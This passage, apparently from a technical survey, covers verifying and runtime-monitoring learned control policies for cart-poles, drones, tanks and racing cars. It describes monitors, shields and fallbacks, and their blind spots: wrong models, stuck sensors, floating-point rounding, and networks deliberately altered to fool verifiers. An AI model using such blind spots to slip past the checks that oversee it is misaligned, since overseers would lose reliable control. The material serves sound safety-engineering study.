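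The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the original one for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. As volumes, both figures correspond to a region about 1.57 times as wide in each direction, and they differ because the cart-pole has 4 state variables and the quadrotor has 12. The guarantee for the original regions was a proof for the linear model, but for the larger regions it is a 1 percent bound on the failure rate in a simulator. None of the policies from four versions of a standard reinforcement learning method passed the test. In the original regions, they failed in 2.6 to 13.7 percent of cart-pole runs and 5.3 to 47.6 percent of quadrotor runs.

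On the real cart-pole, the linear controller and both verified networks kept the pole up, even with a powerful fan blowing at it. The network trained with simulated sensor and motor noise settled much faster than the other network in every test. On the real quadrotor, both networks completed a course of waypoints with and without the fan, but the linear controller failed when the fan was on.

Policies from the first stage of training did worse, although they had passed the same 1 percent test on the original region. The cart-pole policy trained without noise failed to stabilize the system, and neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed the course in Gazebo, which models the drone in more detail than the training simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer. But the later policies also had more training, and the experiment doesn't separate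 the effect of that training from the effect of the larger region.

In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) applied the method to networks small enough for a microcontroller, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each. They trained networks of five sizes at control rates of 50 and 100 decisions per second. Some networks controlled the machine alone, and others added a correction to a fixed linear controller. They then deployed the best verified policy of each type and rate on the real machines.

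| Training and design | Verified, cart-pole | Verified, quadrotor | On the real quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy, network alone | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Completed the course |
| Evolution strategy, network plus linear controller | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Crashed at both rates |
| Reinforcement learning, network alone | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning, network plus linear controller | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |

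The quadrotor design with the best verification record was the one that crashed, although it had also done better than the network alone in Gazebo. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which they had designed from an approximate model of the drone and which performed badly when the real drone differed from that model. On the real cart-pole, the same design oscillated persistently when making 100 decisions per second, and the only verified network trained with plain reinforcement learning was severely unstable. They acknowledge that the guarantees depend on the simulator's fidelity.

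The successful transfers are encouraging, but a few physical tests can't establish a low failure rate. Three flights without a failure, for example, are compatible at 95 percent confidence with a failure rate as high as 63 percent.

### When deployment differs from the sample

All these bounds assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Suppose one sampled run in a thousand takes place on ice, where the policy always fails. A test of 688 runs has about a 50 percent chance of including no runs on ice, and the resulting 1 percent bound is correct for the sampled mix of weather. But in a week when a quarter of the runs are on ice, at least a quarter of all runs fail.

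A bound for the new conditions uses the same two quantities as Suwandi's: q is the probability that a run in use meets conditions more than c times as common there as in the sample. If the failure rate under sampling was at most ε, the failure rate in use is at most

```
q + c ε
```

With ε = 0.01, c = 3 and q = 0.02, the bound is 5 percent. In the ice example, ice is 250 times as common in use as in the sample. Counting ice in q gives a bound of at least 25 percent, and using c = 250 instead gives one above 100 percent.

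The choice of starting states matters in the same way. Curcio and colleagues sample them evenly from the verified region. In 12 dimensions, a region half as wide in every direction contains 1/4,096 of the volume. A policy that failed from every start in that inner region could still satisfy the 1 percent bound, but it would be useless for a drone that usually starts close to its target. A solver's proof covers every permitted start, regardless of how often each occurs, but it still depends on the error band holding in the states reached from the new starts.

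Delgrange and colleagues found a shift of this kind in their own method. They train the agent from starting positions all over a room, but in use it enters through a particular door, so it visits different states. They prove that the guarantees for single rooms still combine into one for the whole route if training covered every state the agent later visits. The combined bound adds a term for errors in the modeled entry positions and multiplies the loss by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

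Moving from a simulator to a real machine can change the dynamics as well as the starting conditions. If every real flight involves a motor delay that the simulator lacks, all real runs lie outside the sampled conditions, so q is 1 and the bound is uninformative, however many simulated runs were clean. A 1 percent bound at 99 percent confidence for the real quadrotor would require 459 clean real flights in the conditions in which it will be used.

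## Can an agent detect that its environment has left the verified model?

A bound from sampled runs cannot be used to detect a change in conditions, so a deployed agent needs a check on its current transitions. Runtime verification is the analysis of a system while it runs. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, recommends it particularly for systems that can only be partly observed. For an agent with a safety proof, the natural check is a monitor that compares each observed transition with the abstract model.

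### Turning the model into a monitor

The lane model with an error band allows a step from x to x' under action u if x' = x + u + d for some error d between −0.05 and 0.05. Eliminating the unknown d before deployment leaves a check that x' is within 0.05 of x + u, which is the same kind of check as for a training log. The monitor must also check that u is the action the verified policy takes at x, because the proof covers only that action.

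*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) automates this step for systems that combine software with continuous motion. It starts with a model that a theorem prover has shown to be safe and the statement "some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one". The prover simplifies this statement until only arithmetic on measured values remains. Each simplification is a proof step, so the final formula provably implies the original statement. The simplification can be very slow, but it happens before deployment, and evaluating the final formula takes time proportional to its length. For a cruise control, the formula for the whole model had 1,111 operators.

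Their running example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds, and a negative flow drains the tank by at most 1 liter per second. If t is the time since the last decision, the monitor is:

```
-1 <= f <= (m - x)/ε       the flow is one the proof permits
x' = x + f t               the level changed as predicted
0 <= t <= ε                the controller ran in time
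x >= 0  and  x' >= 0       the levels are physically possible
```

By the single-run guarantee, the current state is safe if the run started in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements has passed. Monitoring the specification itself, x ≤ m, would be simpler, but the alarm would go off only after the tank had overflowed. Monitoring the tank's invariant, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, would give no earlier warning because it has the same upper limit.

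The monitor is software, so it can have bugs. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the chain of proofs to the executable code of the controller and its monitors, which they tested on robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment matches the model, which the monitors check during the run.

### The alarm comes after the transition

Suppose the tank's maximum level is 1, the controller runs every 2 seconds, and the level is 0.6. The largest permitted flow is 0.2 per second, which should bring the level to 1. If a faulty valve lets in another 0.05 per second, the level reaches 1.1. The monitor detects the mismatch, but the tank has already overflowed. If the controller had chosen a flow of 0.1 per second, the level would have been 0.9 instead of the predicted 0.8, and there would still be time to drain the tank.

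Mitsch and Platzer therefore use three monitors:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before the action takes effect | Whether the proof permits the action |
| Prediction monitor | Before the action takes effect | Whether every next state stays in the invariant if the dynamics deviate by up to a chosen bound |
| Model monitor | After the transition | Whether the model allows what happened |

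If a check fails, a verified fallback action takes over. The controller monitor can prevent harm because it checks each action before it is carried out, and a similar check can screen a language-model agent's tool calls. The prediction monitor would have prevented the overflow because, with a bound of 0.05 per second, it rejects the flow of 0.2 and accepts at most 0.15.

In a simulation of the tank, the controller monitor rejected an unsafe flow after 4 seconds. An extra inflow of 0.05 per second began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it at the next check, at 14 seconds. The fallback then kept the tank from overflowing. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that this worked because the disturbance was small.

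Mitsch and Platzer (2018) return to recovery in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. They prove that replacing a bad control decision before it takes effect keeps the system in its invariant. Their theorem about model violations is weaker than it may sound, because it assumes that the fallback starts from the state before the violating transition and that the system then follows the model. But the monitor can detect the violation only afterwards, and since there is, in their words, "no way of reverting time", the fallback cannot start from that earlier state.

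A real fallback has to be safe from the state in which the violation leaves the system, under dynamics that the model may no longer describe. The unstable system x' = 1.2x + u + d, whose actuator can push by at most 0.1, shows what can go wrong. For errors up to 0.02, its invariant runs from −0.40 to 0.40. Suppose the system is at 0.40 when an unexpected error occurs:

- An error of 0.06 takes it to 0.44. If there are no further errors, a full push at each step brings it back into the invariant in three steps.
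- If the same error is followed by outward errors of just 0.02, which the model allows, the system moves on to 0.448 and keeps drifting away.
- An error of 0.13 takes it to 0.51, from which the actuator cannot bring it back even if every later error is zero.

A guarantee for the fallback therefore needs a second, larger error bound that covers both the violation and what follows it. If the deviation is unbounded, the monitor still warns as early as the measurements allow, but the warning may come too late.

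### Sensor noise and the width of the band

Suppose the lane sensor can be off by 0.02. The monitor subtracts one reading from another, so its estimate of the model error can be off by 0.04. This affects every possible alarm threshold:

| Alarm if the measured error exceeds | False alarms | Missed violations of the 0.05 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Possible even when the true error is zero | None |
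| 0.05 | Possible for true errors above 0.01 | Possible for true errors up to 0.09 |
| 0.09 | None | Possible for true errors up to 0.13 |

No threshold avoids both kinds of mistake if the proof allows errors only up to 0.05. But the three-leaf policy has an error margin of 0.5, so we can redo the proof with a limit of 0.13 and set the alarm at 0.09. Ordinary errors of up to 0.05 then never cause an alarm, and every transition that passes is one that the new model allows. (Noise can also change the action that the policy chooses, which needs its own treatment in the proof.)

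The large margin also lets the alarm go off while the proof still holds. An error of 0.3 triggers the alarm but leaves the vehicle between −1 and 1, where the policy remains safe if later errors are no larger than 0.5. It therefore makes sense to set the alarm well below the largest error that the proof tolerates.

The error limit can't be raised as far for the unstable system, because its invariant shrinks as the limit grows. A higher limit therefore interrupts the agent with fewer alarms but confines it to a smaller region.

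A monitor derived from the tank's exact equation would raise an alarm at almost every real measurement, so Mitsch and Platzer add the expected noise to the model before deriving the monitor. The tank's controller subtracts the largest sensor error from the remaining space. With a reading of 0.6 and a possible error of 0.05, the largest permitted flow falls from 0.2 to 0.175, ignoring clock and valve errors.

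### Keeping several candidate models

A monitor with one model can only report that the model has failed. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The agent repeats these steps:

1. Drop every candidate that does not allow the latest observed transition.
2. Find the actions that are safe according to all the remaining candidates.
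3. Let the reinforcement learning algorithm choose one of these actions, and observe the result.

Suppose the lane vehicle's actuator may be wired either normally (x' = x + u) or backwards (x' = x − u). An action is allowed only if the next state would be between −1 and 1 under both models.

| State | Action | Next state if normal | Next state if reversed | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | No |
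| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.9 | +0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |

At 0.3, one push of −0.5 is safe under both candidates and shows which one is correct. The agent can then use every action that is safe in the correct model. At 0.9, the only action allowed is to do nothing, which has the same result under both candidates, so a vehicle that starts there stays safe but never identifies the correct one.

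Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent is always safe if a correct model is among the initial candidates. The correct model allows every transition that occurs, so step 1 never drops it, and step 2 never permits an action that it rules out. The theorem also requires every state to have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining candidates.

A variant of the algorithm prioritizes actions that can rule out candidate models. In the long run, it finds the correct model with probability 1 if, in every state, there is a safe action for each wrong candidate that would rule it out. The lane example does not meet this condition at 0.9.

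If no candidate model is correct, the guarantee no longer holds, and there may be no warning. A wrong candidate can match every observation until the agent enters a part of the environment where it fails, such as the sloping stretch of road. Observations may also eliminate every candidate. In the published algorithm, an action is available if all remaining candidates permit it, so when none remain, every action is available. An implementation should instead treat an empty list of candidates as an alarm and switch to a fallback.

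The candidate models come from what Fulton and Platzer call verification-preserving model updates, which change a model and its proof together. One update replaces an unknown parameter with a measured value, another adds a disturbance to the equations, and a third replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle. Fulton and Platzer can also fit linear equations to recorded data and derive a controller and a proof from those equations.

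One test of the method used a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied the acceleration. The factor stayed fixed within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the agent had no crashes, compared with 204 for an earlier method, and earned more reward. In another simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. The agent restored the full list of candidate models between the two tasks, because a model that was wrong at the intersection could be right at the crosswalk. The experiments support the algorithm, but they don't show that engineers can list a correct model in advance, because the candidates included one by design.

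A finite list is awkward when the unknown quantity can take any value in a range. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) instead uses one proof that holds for any valid bounds on the unknown quantities, and tightens the bounds during the run. Suppose the lane actuator has unknown strength g and other errors are at most 0.05. If a push of −0.5 moves the vehicle from 0.80 to 0.35, g must be between 0.8 and 1.0. The agent then needs to rule out only the actions that would be unsafe for some g in that range.

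### Shields

A shield monitors a policy's actions and replaces any it rejects. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) use a simple verified program to shield a neural policy. Their method searches for a linear rule that imitates the network while avoiding unsafe states, then for a polynomial invariant that proves the rule safe. If it finds no proof, it tries again with a smaller region of starting states. It keeps adding rules (three for a pendulum) until Z3 confirms that their invariants together contain every permitted starting state.

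Before each action, the shield uses the model to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies in the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the program acts, and the proof guarantees that its action keeps the modeled system in the invariant.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control tasks, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven of them the network never failed and the shield never intervened, but checking every action added 2.0 to 8.7 percent to the running time. The shield prevented the failures in all eight of the other tasks, five of which are in the table.

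| Task | Failures without the shield | Interventions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

Even for the oscillator, the shield changed fewer than 2 percent of the five million decisions, and 74 percent of those interventions stopped an action that really was unsafe. The verified program could run alone without a shield, but it performs worse. On cart-pole it took an average of 1,913 steps to settle, compared with 681 for the shielded network.

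The degree of the invariant's polynomial affects both the number of interventions and the running time. In separate tests, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced the pendulum's interventions from 40,542 to 30,787, because the larger invariant allowed more of the network's actions. For a self-driving task, the same change reduced interventions by only 4 percent and increased the running-time overhead from 7 to 27 percent.

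All these results assume that the shield's model is right. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the cart's pole by 0.15 meters, a network trained on the shorter pole failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. A new shield, built in four minutes, prevented the failures with eight interventions. But they built that shield from equations with the new length. If nobody had noticed the change, the old shield would have kept predicting with the old length.

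A shield with a wrong model can cause an accident. Suppose the lane vehicle is at 0.9, its actuator is wired backwards, and the network proposes +0.2, which would take it to 0.7. The shield predicts 1.1 and substitutes −0.5, which takes the vehicle to 1.4. Because the shield guards only against a bad policy, it needs a separate monitor to detect a bad model, as in VELM.

Zhu and colleagues allow for bounded disturbances in their model, but assume that fitting a normal distribution to data gives accurate bounds. A normal distribution has no largest value, so any bound taken from it covers disturbances only with some probability.

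### Running the shield only where it is needed

More elaborate shields can be much slower. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used a shield with 1,000 logical formulas for an agent that moves among obstacles in two dimensions. Five trained agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, but formal verification found unsafe decisions in all five agents. In further runs, 0.21 to 0.62 percent ended in a collision without the shield, and none did with it. The shield changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions, but it made episodes 31 to 40 times slower because it checked every action.

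Their remedy is to identify in advance where the network is safe without the shield. A sampling method first divides the possible inputs into regions that appear safe and regions that don't. Marabou then tries to prove that the network decides correctly throughout each region that appears safe. There were about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, too many to search quickly at run time, so a clustering step merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

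| Task | Steps with the shield active | Slowdown, full shield | Slowdown, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving among obstacles | 29 to 45% | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times |
| Robot navigation without a map | 1 to 62% | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

The proofs for the first task took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent. For robot navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs to save time, so the decision to switch off the shield had only a statistical guarantee.

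The method also requires knowledge of the environment's dynamics to define which decisions are safe. If the dynamics change, a region that was once provably safe may no longer be, but the shield still stays off there. A model monitor therefore has to keep running everywhere, including where the shield is off.

### Learning the monitor from data

Some environments are random and only partly visible, so the agent can't compare one complete state with the next. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned monitor for this case. In one example, an aircraft approaching a runway detects ground vehicles with noisy cameras. The monitor estimates the probability of a violation within a fixed number of future steps and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold.

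The monitor uses a hidden Markov model, in which the state changes at random and produces observations that reveal only part of it. Skurka and colleagues learn a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. Suppose a range starts at 0.01 to 0.99 and counts as much as 10 observations. If the transition then occurs in 27 of 90 cases, the lower end becomes (10 × 0.01 + 27)/100, or about 0.27, and the upper end becomes about 0.37. Transitions from rarely visited states keep wide ranges.

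During a run, the monitor reports the highest risk that any probabilities within the ranges would give. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the reported risk is never lower than the risk calculated from the true model and the same observations. A theorem shows that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows without limit, if the learner knows the right set of states and possible transitions, but it doesn't give a number of samples after which the ranges are certain to contain the true probabilities.

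The experiments used simulated aircraft landings, a robot avoiding another robot, and the game of snakes and ladders. On one version of the robot task, a monitor that used single learned probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the monitor that used ranges almost always overestimated it. Two methods that learned to predict risk directly from observations were less accurate. In snakes and ladders, the ranges helped less when the researchers hid some state variables from the learner, and even the monitor that used them often underestimated the risk.

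To save data, the learning method looks for observation sequences whose highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, and collects more samples near them. On one robot task, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states. The cautious monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, while the one with single probabilities took 1.8. On the largest landing task, learning did not finish within 12 hours, and on the second largest, every method's estimates were far from the ideal ones.

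A high risk estimate warns of danger within the learned model, but it isn't evidence that the model is wrong. If the environment changes after training, the risk estimates can be too low without triggering any alarm. Detecting such a change takes many transitions, because a single transition can contradict a probabilistic model only if the model gives it zero probability. Suppose a model gives each step a 1 percent chance of a strong gust. One gust is no evidence against the model, but if the model were right, the chance of five or more in 100 steps would be only about 0.3 percent.

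## What if the deployed policy, the sensors or the specification differ from what was checked?

A model monitor works from sensor readings, so it can miss a failure if a sensor is faulty. Suppose the lane vehicle's sensor sticks at 0. The three-leaf policy does nothing, the next reading is 0 again, and every transition passes the check while small gusts push the vehicle out of its lane. Each gust may stay within the model's error band. The mistake is in the line of the formula that assumes the policy reads the true x. The lines for the policy's arithmetic and the specification can be wrong too.

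### Real-number proofs and floating-point policies

Most verifiers treat a network's weights and sums as real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which the processor rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can change with the hardware and the software library, and on parallel processors it can change from run to run.

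Rounding can break a property that holds for the exact formula. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version can decrease. It returns 0.9375 for an input of 15, but about 0.9374999 for an input of about 15.000003.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such differences can invalidate a verifier's results. They studied image classifiers and a verifier that is supposed to find any small change to an image that alters its class. For some images, the verifier reported that no such change existed, but they found one that made the running network give a different answer. Different implementations of the same network had different rounding errors, so each had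 its own failures. (dReal's tolerance δ doesn't cover this kind of rounding.)

Many verifiers now round their own bounds outward, which makes them correct about the real-number network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that this doesn't make them correct about the deployed network. The researchers altered a digit-recognition network so that its behavior depended on the precision or the order of arithmetic operations. One altered version classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11 percent at another. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration failed at least two of the four tests.

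Those networks were built to deceive, and ordinary ones are much less vulnerable. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for errors in the results of a verifier that does its own calculations exactly. For three normally trained 32-bit image classifiers, he found errors only when the image changes were about two millionths or less, which is smaller than the usual sizes. After he deliberately altered the weights, up to 7.9 percent of the verifier's safety claims were false, although the networks were nearly as accurate as before. Rounding is a bigger concern when the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat.

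To address this, Murray bounds how far rounding can move the network's output anywhere in the region, and accepts a proof only if it holds by at least that margin. For digit recognition, the share of images with a proof fell from 95.74 to 95.50 percent. For a harder set of photographs, it fell from 46.12 to 18.90 percent, and measuring the network at higher precision raised it to 32.95 percent. The method loses no proofs at 64-bit precision but can't prove anything at 16-bit.

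A closed-loop proof can often absorb rounding in its error margin. In the lane model the action adds directly to the position, so a rounding error of at most 0.00001 in the action uses at most 0.00001 of the 0.5 margin. Rounding can also change the result of a comparison and send a tree policy to a different leaf, so the formula should allow either leaf near a threshold. The three-leaf policy remains safe when this happens because both actions at x = 0.4 lead to safe states. A proof with no margin, such as the one that used the range from −0.4 to 0.4 as its invariant, cannot tolerate either kind of error.

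The alternative is to verify the exact computation. Szász and colleagues note that bounds are correct for the deployed network if the machine always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst-case order, which they suspect is NP-hard to find.

Software verifiers can also check the code that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose verifiers on 912 such problems, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11 percent correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest. More than a fifth of their verdicts were wrong, so these tools can't yet certify a policy.

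### Compression after verification

Engineers often shrink a network before putting it on a small device. Quantization stores its numbers with fewer bits, and pruning removes some of its connections. Either one produces a different policy, and Cao and colleagues write that compression "inherently invalidates the properties established for the uncompressed model".

In the unstable system x' = 1.2x + u, with pushes of at most 0.1 and no other error, the original policy cancels the offset whenever it can, so the system settles at zero. A compressed version might only be able to output −0.1, 0 or 0.1, and pick the value nearest to the original action. From x = 0.04 the original action is −0.048, which becomes 0, and the offset grows to 0.048. The next action becomes −0.1, which overshoots to about −0.042. The offset keeps swinging from side to side without settling. The range from −0.5 to 0.5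 is still an inductive invariant, so in this case the compressed policy is still safe but no longer stabilizes the system.

If the compressed policy's action always stays within some distance of the original's, one can add that distance to the model error, as with rounding. But such bounds are hard to get. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) reports that existing analyses apply only to particular network designs, and adds an analysis for another design.

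It is safer to compress the network first and then verify the compressed version. This doesn't make verification easier in the worst case, as *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) finds that it remains NP-complete for simple safety properties. But quantizing to integers does remove one difficulty, because integer sums don't depend on the order of addition as long as they don't overflow.

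Cao and colleagues train small policies from the start instead of compressing larger ones, so their statistical tests apply to the same network that the device runs. The policies take up 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes, and each runs on a microcontroller in less than 2.6 percent of the time between decisions.

### Sensor errors in the formula

Most of the proofs so far have given the policy the true state. To allow for a sensor error v, one declares it as another unknown and lets the policy read x + v:

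```
(declare-const v Real)
(assert (and (<= (- 0.55) v) (<= v 0.55)))
(assert (= u (ite (> (+ x v) 0.4) (- 0.5)
             (ite (< (+ x v) (- 0.4)) 0.5 0.0))))
```

With exact dynamics, the three-leaf policy keeps the vehicle's offset between −1 and 1 for sensor errors of up to 0.9. If the dynamics can also be off by 0.05, that limit falls to 0.55. With a larger sensor error, the policy could do nothing at an offset just above 0.95, and a dynamics error of 0.05 would then push the vehicle out of its lane. The sensor and dynamics errors therefore have to be checked together.

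This works if v is bounded. A policy that reads a camera image or a laser scan takes hundreds or thousands of numbers as input. These numbers depend on the surroundings as well as the state, and some of their errors are huge.

### The verified racing car

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) compares a proof of this kind with a physical car. The one-tenth-scale car drives along hallways with right-angled turns at up to about 2.4 meters per second. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of many laser rays. A neural network turns these distances into a steering angle.

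The abstract model described the car's motion with standard equations whose constants were fitted to the car. It calculated each ray's length geometrically from the car's position and heading and the positions of the walls. The researchers trained the networks in this model by reinforcement learning and used a tool called Verisig to compute every state the car could reach.

With 10 of the 12 networks that used 21 rays, Verisig proved that the car never comes within 0.3 meters of a wall during seven seconds of driving, which includes one turn. The car could start anywhere in a 20-centimeter range. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40, because each ray may hit different walls and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of rays. Analyzing the networks took only about a tenth of the computing time.

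Ivanov and colleagues then ran each of the 12 networks on the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unchanged. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the one in the proof. DDPG and TD3 are two reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
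|---|---|---|
| 4 verified, trained with DDPG | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| 6 verified, trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| 2 unverified, trained with DDPG | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

One verified network crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway. The main cause was the LiDAR. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface and doesn't return, the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. The environment model didn't include such rays, so the proofs didn't apply to the inputs the networks received. Covering the shiny surfaces didn't eliminate all the LiDAR faults, and the remaining ones caused the crashes that still occurred.

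The model was fairly accurate for rays that did return, with more than 90 percent of distances within 5 centimeters of its prediction. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behavior when the hallway resembles the model. The table only weakly supports this, since the two unverified networks did as well as the others in the covered hallway. In the unchanged hallway, results depended more on the training algorithm than on whether the network had been verified.

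The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five random rays near the turn. With those rays missing, the network that had crashed every time was safe in 24 percent of simulated runs, and a TD3 network was safe in 83 percent. But they couldn't train a network to cope with the missing rays, so they had no robust policy to verify.

### Putting perception inside the proof

Later work adds a sensor model to the formula in one of two ways. The first bounds the perception error statistically. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats the output of a perception network as the true value plus an error v. It estimates a bound on v from recorded runs, then computes the reachable states with the known equations of motion.

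Conformal prediction supplies the bound. In its simplest form, one records the largest perception error in each of 99 runs and sorts these values. The largest error in a new run from the same conditions is then at most the 95th value with probability at least 95 percent. (This probability covers the luck of drawing the 99 runs as well as the new one.)

A single bound must cover the states where perception is worst, which can make the proof fail unnecessarily. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions with separate bounds. Suppose the lane sensor can be off by 0.7 when the vehicle is within 0.2 of the center, but only by 0.1 elsewhere. A bound of 0.7 everywhere exceeds the limit of 0.55, so the proof fails. With separate bounds it succeeds, because near the center even the wrong action leaves the vehicle within 0.75. On a LiDAR racing car and a simulated car that reads images,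 this approach gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary with time. The guarantee still depends on where the recorded runs took place. Runs from a hallway with its shiny surfaces covered would give a bound that is too small for the same hallway with them uncovered.

The second way replaces the camera with a formula that turns a state into an image, so that a verifier can analyze the whole loop. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, build such a formula by applying geometric changes to an image. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a neural network that produces one image per state. A real camera produces different images of the same scene as the light and weather change, and a single image leaves out this variation.

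Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the image model inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a fixed range. The proof then covers every combination of conditions within those ranges, even if the conditions change at every step. Earlier image models represented this variation with random noise, so a proof over a range of noise values didn't correspond to any particular range of conditions.

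The procedure divides the starting states into small cells, simulates runs from each cell to look for a failure, and then tries to prove the remaining cells safe. A cell counts as settled if it is proved safe or has a confirmed failure. On an emergency braking task with an older image model, the procedure settled every cell, whereas the best previous verifier had left 38 percent of the state space undecided. On the color version of the task, which nobody had verified before, it settled over 80 percent with the new image model.

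Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the image model is faithful. They trained the model on simulated images and measured its accuracy on images not used in training. Abate and colleagues could use dReal to prove an error bound for their neural abstractions because they had the original equation. A real camera has no such equation, so the evidence for an image model has to come from samples.

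### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

A proof is vacuous if it succeeds only because its assumptions contradict one another, as in the earlier example of a typing error. The basic vacuity check is to run the query without the violation, and the solver should return "satisfiable".

That check can miss a contradiction that affects only some states. The policy below has a sign error that makes it steer outward above 0.4. The fourth assertion is meant to describe an actuator that can't push harder than 0.3.

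```
(assert (and (<= (- 1.0) x) (<= x 1.0)))
(assert (= u (ite (> x 0.4) 0.5
             (ite (< x (- 0.4)) 0.5 0.0))))
(assert (= y (+ x u)))
(assert (and (<= (- 0.3) u) (<= u 0.3)))
(check-sat)     ; premises alone: sat
(assert (or (> y 1.0) (< y (- 1.0))))
(check-sat)     ; with the violation: unsat
```

The premises are satisfiable, for example by x = 0, yet the "proof" is wrong about the vehicle. The policy outputs 0.5 whenever x is above 0.4, but the fourth assertion forbids 0.5, so the formula has no transitions from those states. A real actuator would push by 0.3 and take the vehicle from 0.9 to 1.2. The formula should have modeled the actuator as reducing larger commands to 0.3.

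Running the vacuity check once for each leaf catches this mistake, because the premises together with x > 0.4 are unsatisfiable. A more thorough query checks whether any permitted x has no possible next state. An unsatisfiable core that leaves out the violation also shows that the premises contradict one another. If the core leaves out the policy, the property would hold for any policy, and the specification may be too weak to be useful.

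### Specifications that are too weak

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a weak specification. The paper trains language models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification for it assumes the list is non-empty and requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. The verifier accepts this specification because the program satisfies it, and would accept the specification "true" for the same reason.

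Huang and colleagues measure how weak a specification is by running the program, replacing its outputs with wrong ones, and counting how many of the wrong outputs the specification rejects. The stronger specification below also requires the result for a non-empty list to be one of the numbers in that list.

| List | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
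| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

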